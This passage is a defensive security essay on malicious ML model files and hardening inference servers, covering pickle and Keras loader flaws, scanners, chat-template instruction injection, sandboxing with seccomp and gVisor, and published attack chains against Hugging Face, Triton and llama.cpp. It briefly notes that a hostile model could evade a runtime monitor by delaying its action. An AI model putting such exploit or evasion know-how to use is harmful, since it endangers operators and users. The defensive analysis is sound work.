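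Zhou later found a problem in the restricted unpickler itself. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the loader applied an instruction meant for dictionaries to other objects, and did not check a tensor's declared size against the data in the file. A crafted file could use these flaws to corrupt memory and might then execute code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0. According to its documentation, further memory corruption is possible, and a file that loads cleanly can still contain bad index values that make later code read or write outside its memory. Write-xor-execute makes such attacks harder.

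The record doesn't support treating weights_only and safetensors as equally safe, although Bandit, a tool that checks Python code for security mistakes, recommends both in its rule *B614* as the safe alternatives to ordinary loading. Weights_only relies on a restricted unpickler, which is safe only as long as its developers have anticipated every combination of instructions and every other format that the same function accepts, while safetensors has no instructions to restrict.

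### Keras safe mode

A Keras file stores a description of the model's layers along with its weights, so a user can load a complete model without separate code. The loader reads the name and settings of each component and creates the matching Python object. A Lambda layer can hold an arbitrary Python function, and Keras's safe mode is supposed to refuse to load such layers.

In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) collected seven published Keras flaws that take effect during loading. CVE-2025-1550 let attackers execute code even with safe mode on by exploiting how Keras finds and creates components. CVE-2025-9906 let a file make Keras's own code turn off safe mode during loading. The researchers also found that a layer called TFSMLayer loads an external TensorFlow model that safe mode does not control. They reported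 this to the Keras team, which already knew about it internally.

All of these problems come from the feature that makes the format convenient. The loader has to turn names in an untrusted file into working Python objects, and each time, somebody found a name or a route that the developers had not ruled out.

### Scanners

Many older files aren't in an inert format, so hosting sites also scan uploads for signs of attack. Hugging Face runs the most extensive checks, which include an antivirus program, a tool that lists the functions a pickle would import, and scanners from two outside security companies.

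A scanner of this type looks for patterns already linked to attacks. Digregorio and colleagues report that after CVE-2025-1550 was disclosed, Hugging Face added rules from one security company that named the flaw explicitly, but weeks later other scanners on the site still missed files that exploited it. Scanners also make mistakes with older attacks. When the researchers ran ModelScan, an open-source scanner, on a collection of pickle files, it missed 5 of 59 malicious files and flagged 35 of 275 harmless ones.

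Most of these tools examine the serialized model file, so they may miss a hostile Python script in the same folder.

### Code beside the weights

A model file that holds only tensors still needs a program to compute with them. For common designs, the engine or Hugging Face's transformers library already includes that program. The developer of a new design often publishes it as Python files in the model repository instead. If a user sets trust_remote_code to true, the transformers library downloads these files and runs them with all the user's privileges. DeepSeek-R1's repository, for example, includes a Python file that defines the model's configuration.

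In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) measured how common the practice is on five platforms. They counted a repository if it had a tag for custom code or contained Python files with the names that loading libraries look for. On OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library, they counted every repository.

| Platform | Repositories with custom code | All repositories | Share with custom code |
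|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,107,935 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 192,556 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 68,736 | 4.6% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

The counts add up to 46,097 repositories with code that executes when someone loads the model, which Siddiq and colleagues report as about 45,000. The transformers library runs such code only if the user has consented. The total also includes some duplication. OpenCSG gained 3,863 of its repositories in August 2024 alone, soon after it introduced a feature for copying repositories from other sites in bulk. But the total doesn't reflect how many people use each repository, so DeepSeek-R1 counts the same as any other.

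The researchers then examined what the code does. They traced which functions a program can reach from the files that start the loading process, which narrowed 128,487 Python files to 67,009. They ran three tools that look for insecure programming, including Bandit, and one, YARA, that looks for known malware. They found a lot of careless programming but no clear evidence of embedded malware. Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, mostly for a minor issue with how programmers check assumptions. YARA flagged 7%, but over 80% of its matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics format.

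Some of the less frequent findings matter more here. On Hugging Face, one tool found 1,557 places where the custom code used pickle with PyTorch, so a repository can offer its weights as safetensors and still contain a script that unpickles another file. Bandit found 3,803 downloads from Hugging Face that did not fix a version, so what they fetch could change after someone reviewed the code.

Siddiq and colleagues read roughly 600 developer discussions and found that many users believed trust_remote_code only allowed the library to read metadata. Others confused it with choosing a particular version of a model. Some understood the danger and copied and edited the model's files by hand rather than enable it. None of the five platforms runs the custom code in a comprehensive sandbox, and only OpenMMLab has maintainers review every contribution. Hugging Face's "verified" badge confirms an organisation's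 identity but does not mean that anyone has audited its code.

An operator can refuse custom code and serve only architectures built into the engine. This works only if the engine enforces the refusal, and vLLM did not always do so.

### Graphs and chat templates

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has a format called SavedModel that stores a graph of operations that the library carries out. Most of these operations are arithmetic, but TensorFlow also has legitimate ones that read and write files or use the network. In the TensorAbuse study, Zhu and colleagues built models that misuse them. Their four attacks plant a Python file that replaces a common library, send a private file to a remote server, reveal the victim's network address, and make a remote login possible. Digregorio and colleagues reproduced all four.

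The attacks happen during inference, so a check that runs only while the model loads finishes before they start. They use operations that TensorFlow officially supports, executed in an order the attacker chose, rather than a Python function hidden in the file. TensorFlow's developers can't remove these operations without breaking legitimate models that need them.

Chat templates are a smaller and less obvious case. A chat template is a short program, usually written in Jinja, that turns a list of messages into the single text that a chat model expects. It comes with the model, either in a configuration file or, in the GGUF format that llama.cpp uses, in the same file as the weights. The package llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, had a flaw (CVE-2024-34359) because it processed templates without Jinja's sandbox. A GGUF file with inert tensors could therefore execute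 Python code through its template. The developers fixed this by turning the sandbox on. Even a sandboxed template controls the text that the model reads, so its author can add instructions that neither the user nor the operator wrote.

### Watching what a model does to the machine

All the defences so far depend on the contents of the file. Digregorio and colleagues propose ignoring the format and watching how the model affects the computer. Ordinary programs, such as text editors and web browsers, use files and networks in very different ways, but PyTorch models do almost the same things while they load. If a model contacts a remote server while loading from a local file, something is probably wrong.

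Their tool, RE-MOAT, records every system call during one phase of a model's life, such as loading or inference. It translates the calls into actions, such as reading a particular file or starting a process, and compares these actions with a list of those expected for that library and phase. The researchers built the lists from 600 harmless models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new kind of action by hand. No list has more than 21 entries.

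In tests, RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks without any rule written for a specific flaw. The attacks covered eight published flaws, the TFSMLayer problem and TensorAbuse. RE-MOAT also flagged 23 of 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Their behaviour ranged from running system commands to giving an attacker remote control.

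The absence of false alarms in such a large sample is impressive, but it doesn't show how many malicious files the tool missed, because the researchers inspected only the files it flagged. The test covered only loading, so it would not have revealed attacks that run only during inference. The researchers also left out files larger than 16 GiB and excluded about 12% of those they had collected because the models needed additional software. Such models may be more likely to behave unusually.

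A third test compared RE-MOAT with other tools on 334 pickle files from an earlier study. The outcome depends on which files count as malicious. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled 21 files as harmless, and the table gives the error rates under both sets of labels.

| Tool | Harmless files rejected (their labels) | Malicious files missed (their labels) | Harmless files rejected (earlier labels) | Malicious files missed (earlier labels) |
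|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-MOAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.2% |
| weights_only | 42.5% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Fickling | 42.5% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| PickleBall | 26.5% | 0% | 20.5% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 12.7% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| ModelTracer | 0.4% | 28.8% | 0.4% | 47.5% |

Fickling checks a pickle's imports against a list of trusted libraries, PickleBall builds a separate list for each library from that library's source code, and ModelTracer watches for a few suspicious calls at run time.

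Of the 21 disputed files, 18 only print a message when loaded, much like the Greeting example. RE-MOAT does not flag them because printing does no damage. Someone who wants model files to be inert would still want a loader to refuse them, because each one runs code its author chose, and the same author could later publish a harmful version. The earlier labels fit that goal better, and by those labels RE-MOAT misses a quarter of the malicious files.

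The weights_only loader blocked every malicious file, but it also rejected well over a third of the harmless ones, which helps to explain why people turn it off. The tests covered only attacks that were already known, and the version tested, PyTorch 2.8.0, still contained the memory-corruption flaw that Zhou reported in January 2026.

RE-MOAT does not protect against a model that detects the monitoring and delays any malicious action until the monitoring ends. Digregorio and colleagues say they know of no such models in circulation, but malware authors have long used this technique elsewhere. The tool currently logs violations without stopping them, so it is better suited to scanning models than to protecting against them. Blocking the unexpected actions would in effect sandbox the loader.

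### "Models are programs"

Some maintainers of these libraries doubt that model files can ever be just data. PyTorch's security policy states that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. TensorFlow's security policy states the same position. By this reasoning, a safer file format gives users false confidence, because they still have to run the model.

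Supporters of inert formats can accept that a model is a program and still reject the conclusion, because the code and the weights can come from different places. Thousands of models share a few common architectures, so a small group of developers can write and review the code once, and anyone can then supply the weights. PyTorch's policy itself recommends distributing the weights and the Python code independently. Siddiq and colleagues found that over 98% of the repositories on Hugging Face had no custom code, which suggests that this is realistic for most models.

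Digregorio and colleagues object that this only shifts trust to the architecture code and its dependencies. They are right that operators must still trust some code, but trusting one engine that many people examine is much safer than trusting every stranger who uploads a file. The objection is much stronger against Keras and TensorFlow files, which describe computations as well as numbers. No file format can remove the need to trust the weights either, because weights that cannot run code may still contain a backdoor that changes the model's outputs.

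Sources disagree about how far the change has progressed. Matt White, a Linux Foundation executive, calls safetensors "a de facto standard for open-weight model distribution" in the foundation's announcement. Siddiq and colleagues describe adoption as low, although their counts cover custom code, not file formats. Both descriptions may be partly right. Prominent new models usually come as safetensors, but Digregorio and colleagues still collected 88,789 files in PyTorch's and Keras's older, riskier formats from repositories updated in 2025. Converting an old pickle to safetensors still carries some risk, because somebody has to load the pickle once to extract the numbers, preferably on an isolated machine.

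## Third position: isolate the serving process as if it were hostile

Signing controls which programs a machine runs, and an inert format keeps code out of the model file. Neither helps much if the engine mishandles its input, and engines are too large for anyone to rule that out. The Debian package that includes llama.cpp's *Security Policy* contains about 405,000 lines of C and C++, languages in which a single memory error can let an attacker execute code.

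The third position assumes that an attacker will find such a mistake and take over the serving process. The operator decides beforehand what the process may access, and the kernel or a hypervisor enforces the decision, so the process cannot reverse it. Once a serving process has loaded its model, it needs little from the rest of the machine. If it can't open other files, contact other machines or start programs, an attacker who takes it over gains little beyond what is already in its memory.

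Isolation is attractive mainly because the operator doesn't have to predict the attack. The same restrictions apply whether the attacker came in through a pickle, a malformed image or a bug that nobody has found yet. They also hold when the engine's own safety settings fail. For example, vLLM's setting for refusing a model's custom code did not always work, but a kernel rule against outbound connections would still have applied to that code. Isolation also works well with Python engines and run-time compilers, which are awkward to restrict to approved code.

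### How the sandboxes work

With seccomp, a process gives the kernel a small filter program, which the kernel runs every time the process makes a system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments, and determines whether the kernel carries out the call, returns an error or ends the process. The process can add more filters later but can't remove any, and any program it starts inherits them. Because the filter receives only the raw values of the arguments, it can't read text that is passed by its address, such as a file name. Seccomp can therefore stop a process from opening files, but can't allow access to one folder and forbid another.

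Landlock, in Linux since version 5.13, lets a process restrict its own access to files. The process specifies which folders it can use and what it can do in each, and the kernel enforces those limits from then on. This doesn't require administrator rights.

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a resource that the whole machine normally shares. In a new mount namespace, a process sees only the folders that the operator puts there. A new network namespace starts with no outside connection. Docker and similar tools create a container by combining several namespaces with a seccomp filter and limits on memory and processor time.

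All three controls leave the host exposed to bugs in its own kernel, which still handles the permitted system calls. Google's gVisor, a kernel that runs as an ordinary program, removes most of that exposure. It intercepts the sandboxed process's system calls and carries them out itself, with its own file and network code, and it uses a much smaller set of operations from the host's kernel. An attacker who exploits a bug in gVisor's kernel ends up inside a process that a seccomp filter restricts.

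A microVM goes further by giving the process its own full Linux kernel on virtual hardware. Amazon's Firecracker, a well-known example, offers only a handful of virtual devices because each one adds code that an attacker could target.

| Mechanism | What it restricts | What the process still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Seccomp | Kinds of system call | The kernel, the files and the network |
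| Landlock | Folders and, in newer kernels, some network ports | The kernel and anything the list allows |
| Namespaces | Which files, networks and processes are visible | The kernel |
| gVisor | All system calls, which a substitute kernel handles | A small part of the kernel's functions |
| MicroVM | Everything outside the virtual hardware | The hypervisor, the virtual devices and the processor |

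### What isolation costs

The slowdown from isolation depends on how often a process crosses the boundary. A seccomp filter adds a short check to each system call, and Landlock adds one mainly when the process opens a file. gVisor adds more overhead to each call because a second program handles it. In a microVM, system calls go to the guest's own kernel at nearly normal speed, but network and disk traffic passes through virtual devices, and every guest needs memory for its kernel.

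Sandboxing should slow inference less than most workloads. Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, argues that machine-learning programs make few system calls and exchange most of their data with the GPU through shared memory, where gVisor adds no overhead. He gives no measurements, but arithmetic supports him. If a sandbox adds two microseconds to each system call and a worker makes 100 calls per step, a 20-millisecond step takes 1% longer. With 10,000 calls, it takes twice as long, so an operator should count the engine's calls before relying on the argument.

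Compatibility is the better-documented drawback. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day, in which models practise programming tasks. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) compared 74,379 test cases in ordinary containers and under gVisor. In ordinary containers, 86.78% passed. Under gVisor, 85.18% passed at first and 86.91% passed after repairs. Although the overall pass rates were close after repairs, gVisor did three points better on one dataset and about one point worse on another.

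The comparison measured whether programs gave correct results, not how fast they ran, and it covered programming tasks on CPUs rather than inference. The failures it found still show the kinds of problems to expect. gVisor lacked some system calls and implemented another incorrectly, which made a terminal program use 96.6% of a CPU core while idle. Slower system calls also exposed timing bugs in build tools.

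Tan and colleagues preferred gVisor to microVMs mainly because of cost. They say microVMs need physical machines, while gVisor also runs inside the virtual machines that cloud providers rent out, though some providers do allow virtual machines inside virtual machines. Perot adds that gVisor does not isolate code on the GPU, which still depends on the driver and the hardware for isolation.

### A policy in two phases

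An engine needs many more permissions while it loads a model than while it answers requests. A single policy for the whole life of the process has to allow everything either phase needs. It is safer to let the process load the model and then revoke the permissions it no longer needs.

This example uses a compiled engine that serves one model on a CPU, from a file another program has already downloaded. The names in brackets are the main Linux system calls involved.

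| | Needed while loading | Needed while serving | Revoked between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read the libraries, weights, tokenizer and configuration (openat, read) | Write to a log that is already open (write) | Opening any file |
| Network | Create a socket and listen on a port (socket, bind, listen) | Accept connections and exchange data on them (accept4, recvfrom, sendto) | Creating sockets and connecting to other machines |
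| Memory | Map the weights and make library code executable (mmap, mprotect) | Obtain and release working memory (mmap, munmap) | Making any memory executable |
| Programs and threads | Start worker threads (clone) | Pause and wake those threads (futex) | Starting programs or new processes |

The engine maps the weights and opens its listening port before it installs the seccomp filter, because a process can keep using a file or socket after it loses the right to open new ones. The filter has to cover every thread, but seccomp applies it to threads individually unless the process asks for all of them at once.

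Both phases use mmap, so the filter can't block it entirely, but it can check the call's arguments and reject only requests for executable memory. If the engine also has to start threads while serving, the filter must distinguish new threads from new processes. The older clone call passes this information in an argument the filter can read, but the newer clone3 stores it in memory the filter can't read. Filters therefore commonly report clone3 as unimplemented, and the standard C library falls back to clone.

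The plan's weakness is that the engine still has its broad loading rights when it reads the model file, perhaps the most dangerous input it will ever receive. Because filters can only add restrictions, the engine can give up some rights early. If it will never need to make outbound connections or start programs, it can drop both abilities before it opens the weights. Landlock can limit what it reads at that point to the model's folder. A hostile file that takes over the engine during loading can then steal very little.

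Larger engines are harder to confine this way. vLLM compiles code at startup, so it also needs a compiler and a writable cache folder while loading. If it compiles again while serving, the operator can't forbid executable memory at all.

### The sandbox built into llamafile

Mozilla.ai's llamafile packages llama.cpp, and often a model with it, as a single executable file. According to its documentation, the server restricts itself in much this way. On Linux it installs a seccomp filter that lets the server accept connections but not make them. The filter also stops the server from starting programs and from writing, creating or deleting files, except in a few folders that certain options need. The documentation describes the ban on outgoing connections as the most valuable restriction, because it stops a compromised server from sending data to a machine the attacker chooses.

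The server can still read any file its user account can, because some requests name files that llamafile can't know in advance. The `--confine-reads` option uses Landlock to limit reading to the program and the folders that hold the weights and other listed content. The limit applies to whole folders, so anything else stored beside the weights stays readable.

The exceptions cover most of the ways people run llamafile. The sandbox works only on Linux and OpenBSD. The default command starts a chat interface and a server in one process, and llamafile skips the sandbox in this case because the interface has to connect to the server. It also skips the sandbox whenever it loads GPU support, since GPU drivers need access to devices that none of its rule sets allow. The documentation calls this "the common production case". Features that need outgoing connections, such as tools that run on the server,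 get a looser filter that still blocks writing files and starting programs. Users can turn the sandbox off entirely with `--unsecure`.

When a system can't support the sandbox, or a mode is incompatible with it, llamafile logs this and runs without it. That is convenient on a laptop, but an operator who depends on the sandbox should check that it is active. The process also imposes the sandbox on itself, so somebody who distributes a hostile llamafile can leave it out. To guard against that, the user has to run the file inside an external sandbox.

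### What vLLM and llama.cpp leave to the operator

Most of the protections in vLLM's security guide are outside the engine, and the operator has to set them up. When vLLM runs across several machines, the traffic between them is insecure by default, so the machines need an isolated network. Even on a single machine, a PyTorch component that vLLM uses can open a port on every network interface and accept connections from anywhere. The developers recommend a firewall that blocks every port except the API server's.

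The server's API key covers only certain web addresses. Another address, /invocations, gives the same access to the model without a key, and anyone who can reach /pause can stop the server from generating text. The guide recommends a reverse proxy, a separate server that stands in front of vLLM and forwards only requests to approved addresses. A flaw in versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 supports this advice, since it let clients use the API without the key, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026).

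vLLM lets a client send the web address of an image, which the server then downloads. This conflicts with the two-phase policy because it requires outgoing connections while serving. Without a list of permitted domains, a client can also use this feature to make the server contact internal services. An operator who wants to forbid outgoing connections has to ask clients to put the image itself in the request.

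llama.cpp's policy, in the copy that Debian packaged in early 2026, tells users always to run untrusted models in a sandbox such as a container or a virtual machine. It also tells them not to use llama-server, the project's own web server, on an untrusted network. Keeping customers apart on a shared machine is the operator's responsibility. On 11 January 2026 the maintainers merged a change to "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". The policy now excludes the web interface, experimental features and bugs in the server that let an attacker block service.

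A July 2026 report (Corona, 2026), for example, described an attack through llama-server's web interface that can run arbitrary shell commands, depending on which tools the operator has enabled. By default, the interface asks the user before each use of a tool, but the user can turn this confirmation off. An API key doesn't help if the victim's browser already has it. Corona posted the problem publicly, as the project's rules asked, and listed a sandbox among the remedies. A small volunteer team can reasonably set such limits, but people who install the server without reading the policy get little of the isolation it relies on.

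### A hostile model on a shared service

In 2024 the security company Wiz tested Hugging Face's Inference API, which let people try the site's models on shared machines. The researchers copied the model gpt2, added a pickle that opened a remote shell, and uploaded the result as a private model. When they sent it a request, the service loaded the pickle and ran their code.

The serving process ran in a container in Amazon's cloud, on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, which distributes containers over many machines. From inside the container, the researchers could reach the cloud's metadata service, which gave them the credentials of the machine running the container. To use these on the cluster, they needed the cluster's name, which they found in a label that the same credentials let them read. They could then list the cluster's containers and obtain secrets that could have led them to other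 customers' models.

Wiz calls this a container escape but describes no exploit of a kernel flaw. gVisor or a microVM with the same network access would have made no difference. Blocking access to the metadata service would have kept the attack inside one container. Wiz recommends setting the service's replies to expire after one network hop, so they never reach a container one hop further away.

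The researchers also tested Spaces, which hosts customers' applications. The running application was well isolated, so they put their code into the build step that prepares it. From there they could overwrite other customers' container images in a shared store, because the store lacked authentication. Operators should sandbox the build as carefully as the server.

Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues in the report and had much more strictly separated the areas where models run. It continued to accept pickle files, with scans and warnings, because so many people still used them. In effect, it relied on isolation where it could not insist on a file format that cannot execute code.

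### Pickle between machines

Pickled data can also reach a server over the network. In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security noticed that Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications on its models, received messages through a function in the Python interface of ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. The function unpickles whatever arrives, and the connection required no authentication, so anyone who could reach the port could execute code.

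The researchers then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces the spread to copying, and SGLang's file began with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some clearly belonging to production inference servers.

Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats that carry only data. NVIDIA added a check that each message's sender holds a secret key. When Oligo Security published its account, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable.

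The vLLM flaw affected only the older of vLLM's two engine designs, and only when one model ran across several machines. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165*, the secondary machines connected to the primary one and unpickled what it sent. Oligo Security counts the flaw as fixed because vLLM had made its newer design the default. But according to the developers' notice, GitHub's *GHSA-9pcc-gvx5-r5wm* (2025), they decided not to repair the old design because a repair would have been invasive, and they told its users to rely on a secure network.

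A firewall that admits only the cluster's own machines would have kept outsiders away from all these ports. It would not have stopped an attacker who had already taken over vLLM's primary machine, because the secondary machines had to accept its messages. A seccomp filter would have limited what the attacker's Python code could do on the secondary machines, but the code would still have run. A message format that cannot carry code removes the flaw, so here the second position gives better protection, and isolation is a useful backup.

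### The Triton server

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which is unrelated to the Triton compiler, runs models from many machine-learning libraries. Its component for Python models has a C++ core and a separate process that loads and runs the model. The two exchange data through a region of shared memory with a long random name, and the security of this exchange depends on the name staying secret.

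Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* shows how an outsider could learn and use the name of the shared memory region that carries private messages between two of the server's processes. An oversized request produced an error message containing the full name. Triton also let clients ask it to read inputs from shared memory and write outputs there, but it did not check whether the region belonged to the client. An attacker could therefore supply the internal name and use ordinary requests to read and change the private messages. Wiz reports that this can lead to full control of the server, but withheld the last steps. NVIDIA released a fix on 4 August 2025.

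Every step in the published attack chain was a normal API call, so a sandbox around the whole server would have allowed it. A reverse proxy that blocked remote clients from the shared-memory feature would have stopped the chain at its second step. If an attacker had completed the chain, a ban on outgoing connections would have made it harder to steal models or reach other machines.

A system-call filter would work better against a second flaw from the same year. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23316* (2025) describes how an attacker could hide an operating-system command in a model's name and have the server run it. A filter that forbids starting programs would stop the command, but it would also stop the server from starting legitimate helper processes, so an operator would have to load all models before applying the filter.

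Wiz mentions two earlier vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's software, from 2024 and 2025, that let code escape from a container. Anyone who relies on a container alone therefore trusts both the shared kernel and the GPU vendor's software.

### llama.cpp in 2026

The largest case so far this year concerns llama.cpp, the engine underneath many programs that run models on personal computers and phones. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) reports ten vulnerabilities in it. The project had closed several of the researchers' reports without a fix. On 1 June 2026, five vulnerabilities were still open, including the two most severe, and the researchers published their own patches.

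The two severe flaws are in llama-server's option to unload an idle model to save memory. A thread that handles a request first checks that the model is loaded, then reads the request. If the idle timer runs out while the thread is reading a long request, the main thread releases the model. The request thread then keeps using the released memory to look up tokens. The attacker can fill that memory with their own data by sending messages of about 17,800 bytes.

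This worked about once in 100 attempts and gave the researchers control over an address from which the processor read data. They did not go on to execute code, which would also require finding where the system had placed its libraries in memory and building a convincing fake of the released data. The flaw is exposed only when the idle option is on, so an operator can avoid it by leaving the option off. Even if the attack succeeded, a filter like llamafile's would stop the attacker from starting programs or making outbound connections. Chamberlain (2026) opened an entry for one of the flaws in Red Hat's bug tracker on 12 August so that package maintainers would check whether their copies contain it.

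Tokarev and Itach do report executing code through a related flaw in llama.cpp's sample code for Android, which makes it more informative about sandboxes. An app could release the model's working data while another thread was still using it, for instance when the user left the chat screen. The researchers had no memory that was both writable and executable, so they chained together functions that already existed in the app. They could not get a shell because Android's seccomp and SELinux rules block the usual way of starting one, so they targeted what the app itself could reach, such as its private files, stored passwords and network connection.

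### Splitting what the process holds

The Android case illustrates the main objection to isolation. A sandbox blocks a process from accessing what it doesn't need, but a serving process needs the weights and the users' conversations, which are often the most valuable data on the machine. An attacker who controls the process can read both without leaving the sandbox.

The best reply is to divide the engine into several processes so that no single one holds everything. Browsers have long worked this way, and Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* applies the method to models. Chrome's developers treat the code that runs a model like any other code in a memory-unsafe language, so it must run in a sandbox if it handles complicated untrusted data. Images, audio and video are the riskiest inputs and must be decoded in a sandboxed process, either the model's own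 or a separate one that passes on only simple values. The developers also assume that anyone who controls part of a model's input controls all of its output, so whatever reads the output must treat it as untrusted too.

A serving engine could follow the same plan:

| Process | What it can reach | What an attacker gains by taking it over |
|---|---|---|
| Media decoder | One image or recording at a time, without files or network | A false picture for one request |
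| API server | Client connections and the text of requests, without weights or GPU | The conversations that pass through it |
| Worker | Weights, cache and GPU, without network | Weights and cached conversations, with the API server as the only way out |

vLLM already has a similar division, but uses it only to share out the work. To gain security from the division, an operator would have to give each process its own restrictions, and the processes would have to stop trusting one another's messages. Triton had two processes as well, and the unguarded memory between them gave the attacker his way in.

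Isolating the worker can make the model's weights much slower to steal. Suppose the API server accepts only token numbers from the worker, drawn from a vocabulary of 128,000. Each number can carry about 17 bits, so a hijacked worker that produces 1,000 tokens a second could leak about 2,100 bytes a second. At that rate, stealing a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each would take more than two years. At 10,000 tokens a second it would take about eleven weeks, during which clients would receive nonsense. An attacker who disguised the data as plausible text would need longer.

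The same limit does little to protect conversations. At 1,000 tokens a second, a hostile worker could send out 4,000 characters of a user's chat in about two seconds, and it holds many users' text at once because it processes their requests in batches. An operator can give each customer a separate worker, but every worker needs its own copy of the weights in GPU memory, and the customers no longer share the batches that make inference cheap.

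## Can an inference engine work without compiling code while it runs?

vLLM produces new machine code whenever it starts with an empty cache, and so do several libraries that inference engines rely on. Nobody can approve this code before it exists, so an operator who wants to run only approved code has to compile it on another machine, give up the benefits of compiling it, or relax the approval requirement.

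Engines compile at run time to go faster. Suppose a function doubles every number in a large array, adds one, and replaces negative results with zero. Without a compiler, PyTorch runs three GPU kernels, each of which reads the whole array from GPU memory and writes it back. A compiler can fuse the three operations into one kernel that reads and writes the array only once. In such simple operations, most of the time goes to moving data to and from memory, so the fused version can be almost three times as fast.

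Engineers can also write fused GPU kernels by hand, but vLLM supports hundreds of models on many kinds of hardware. *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM* (Govedič, Zou and colleagues) presents torch.compile as a way to shift this work from model developers to a compiler.

### One call to torch.compile

For the array function, torch.compile goes through these steps on an NVIDIA GPU:

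1. TorchDynamo, the front end, reads the function's Python bytecode and records the tensor operations as a graph. It replaces the bytecode with a version that calls the compiled code, and adds checks on details such as the array's shape. If a later call fails a check, PyTorch may compile again.
2. TorchInductor, the back end, fuses the operations and writes source code. It uses Triton for the parts that run on the GPU, C++ for any that run on the CPU, and a Python file to tie them together. According to PyTorch, the results go by default into a folder under /tmp named after the user.
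3. Python imports the generated Python file.
4. If there is C++ source, PyTorch finds a C++ compiler on the machine and starts it. (The code for this is visible in the copy of PyTorch that Google keeps for Android.) The compiler writes a shared library, which the process loads.
5. Triton translates its source through several intermediate languages into PTX, NVIDIA's portable assembly language for GPUs. PyTorch often does this in helper processes, so that it can compile several GPU kernels at once.
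6. Triton starts ptxas, NVIDIA's assembler, which turns the PTX into a cubin, a file of machine code for one type of GPU.
7. Python also needs a launcher, a small piece of CPU code that passes arguments to the GPU kernel. An older Chinese walk through Triton's source, *Triton 源码初步研读*, shows Triton writing a C file for this and building a shared library from it. Recent versions of PyTorch can often use a ready-made launcher instead.
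8. The process reads the cubin and hands it to the GPU's driver. If TorchInductor has prepared several versions, it times them and keeps the fastest.

According to Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025), Triton leaves a folder on disk for each GPU kernel, containing the cubin, the PTX, three earlier intermediate forms and a description of the settings.

The following table shows how four Linux controls affect these steps when the cache folder is on a file system that forbids execution. The entries follow from how Linux enforces each control, not from a test of a running engine.

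| Step | No-execute file system | Ban on starting programs | Ban on writable-then-executable memory | Signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the graph and rewrite the bytecode | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Write source files and import the Python one | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops the import only if Python requests the check |
| Run the C or C++ compiler | No effect | Stops it | No effect | Stops it unless the compiler is on the list |
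| Load the new shared library | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| Translate Triton source into PTX | No effect | Stops the helper processes | No effect | No effect |
| Run ptxas | No effect | Stops it | No effect | Stops it unless ptxas is on the list |
| Hand the cubin to the driver | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The ban on writable-then-executable memory (W^X) stops none of torch.compile's steps. The process loads the new CPU code from files, and the CPU never executes the GPU code. On a GPU server, torch.compile therefore conflicts with code signing much more than with W^X. The ban can still break other parts of an engine, such as oneDNN, a library that PyTorch uses for arithmetic on CPUs, because it assembles machine code directly in memory.

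No control in the table stops the last step, because to the kernel it looks like a process reading a data file and communicating with a device. Removing the compilers prevents the engine from making a new cubin, but the operator needs another way to keep it from loading one that an attacker supplied.

vLLM's developers guarantee that torch.compile finishes all its work before the server answers any request, since a compilation in the middle of serving would hold up the whole engine. The operator can therefore forbid new programs and libraries as soon as the server is ready. The guarantee covers only torch.compile, however. vLLM also contains Triton GPU kernels that people wrote by hand, and Triton compiles a new variant when one of these first meets a new combination of argument types and constants.

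### Other compilers in the process

The CUDA driver, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, contains a compiler. Libraries usually come with cubins for several generations of GPU, and often with PTX for newer ones. If no cubin fits the GPU, the driver compiles the PTX when the process loads it and keeps the results in a separate cache. The forum thread *Profiling torch.compile* describes having to turn off this cache with the setting CUDA_CACHE_DISABLE to time a cold start. That setting stops the caching but not the compiling. Another setting, CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT, makes the driver ignore PTX embedded in programs, so a GPU kernel without a suitable cubin fails to load. An operator can use it to check whether an installation contains machine code for its GPUs.

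FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels for the attention step in language models, can compile the variants an engine needs on first use. The result is a shared library, so a no-execute file system or a signature check stops it from loading. FlashInfer's developers also publish prebuilt kernels. DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's library for multiplying matrices, also compiles its kernels at run time, but it produces cubins, which are GPU binaries. It can call a compiler library inside the process instead of starting a separate program, so even the ban on starting programs may not stop it.

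XLA, Google's compiler for machine learning, compiles a whole model's graph into code for CPUs, GPUs or Google's own accelerators. On a CPU, it generates machine code in memory, so a ban on memory that is first writable and then executable would block it. The compiler for Amazon's AI chips uses XLA's graph language, HLO, as an intermediate step. According to AWS's *Compilation Cache*, compiling a large graph can take more than several minutes, and every machine repeats the work unless there is a shared cache.

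### Compiling before deployment

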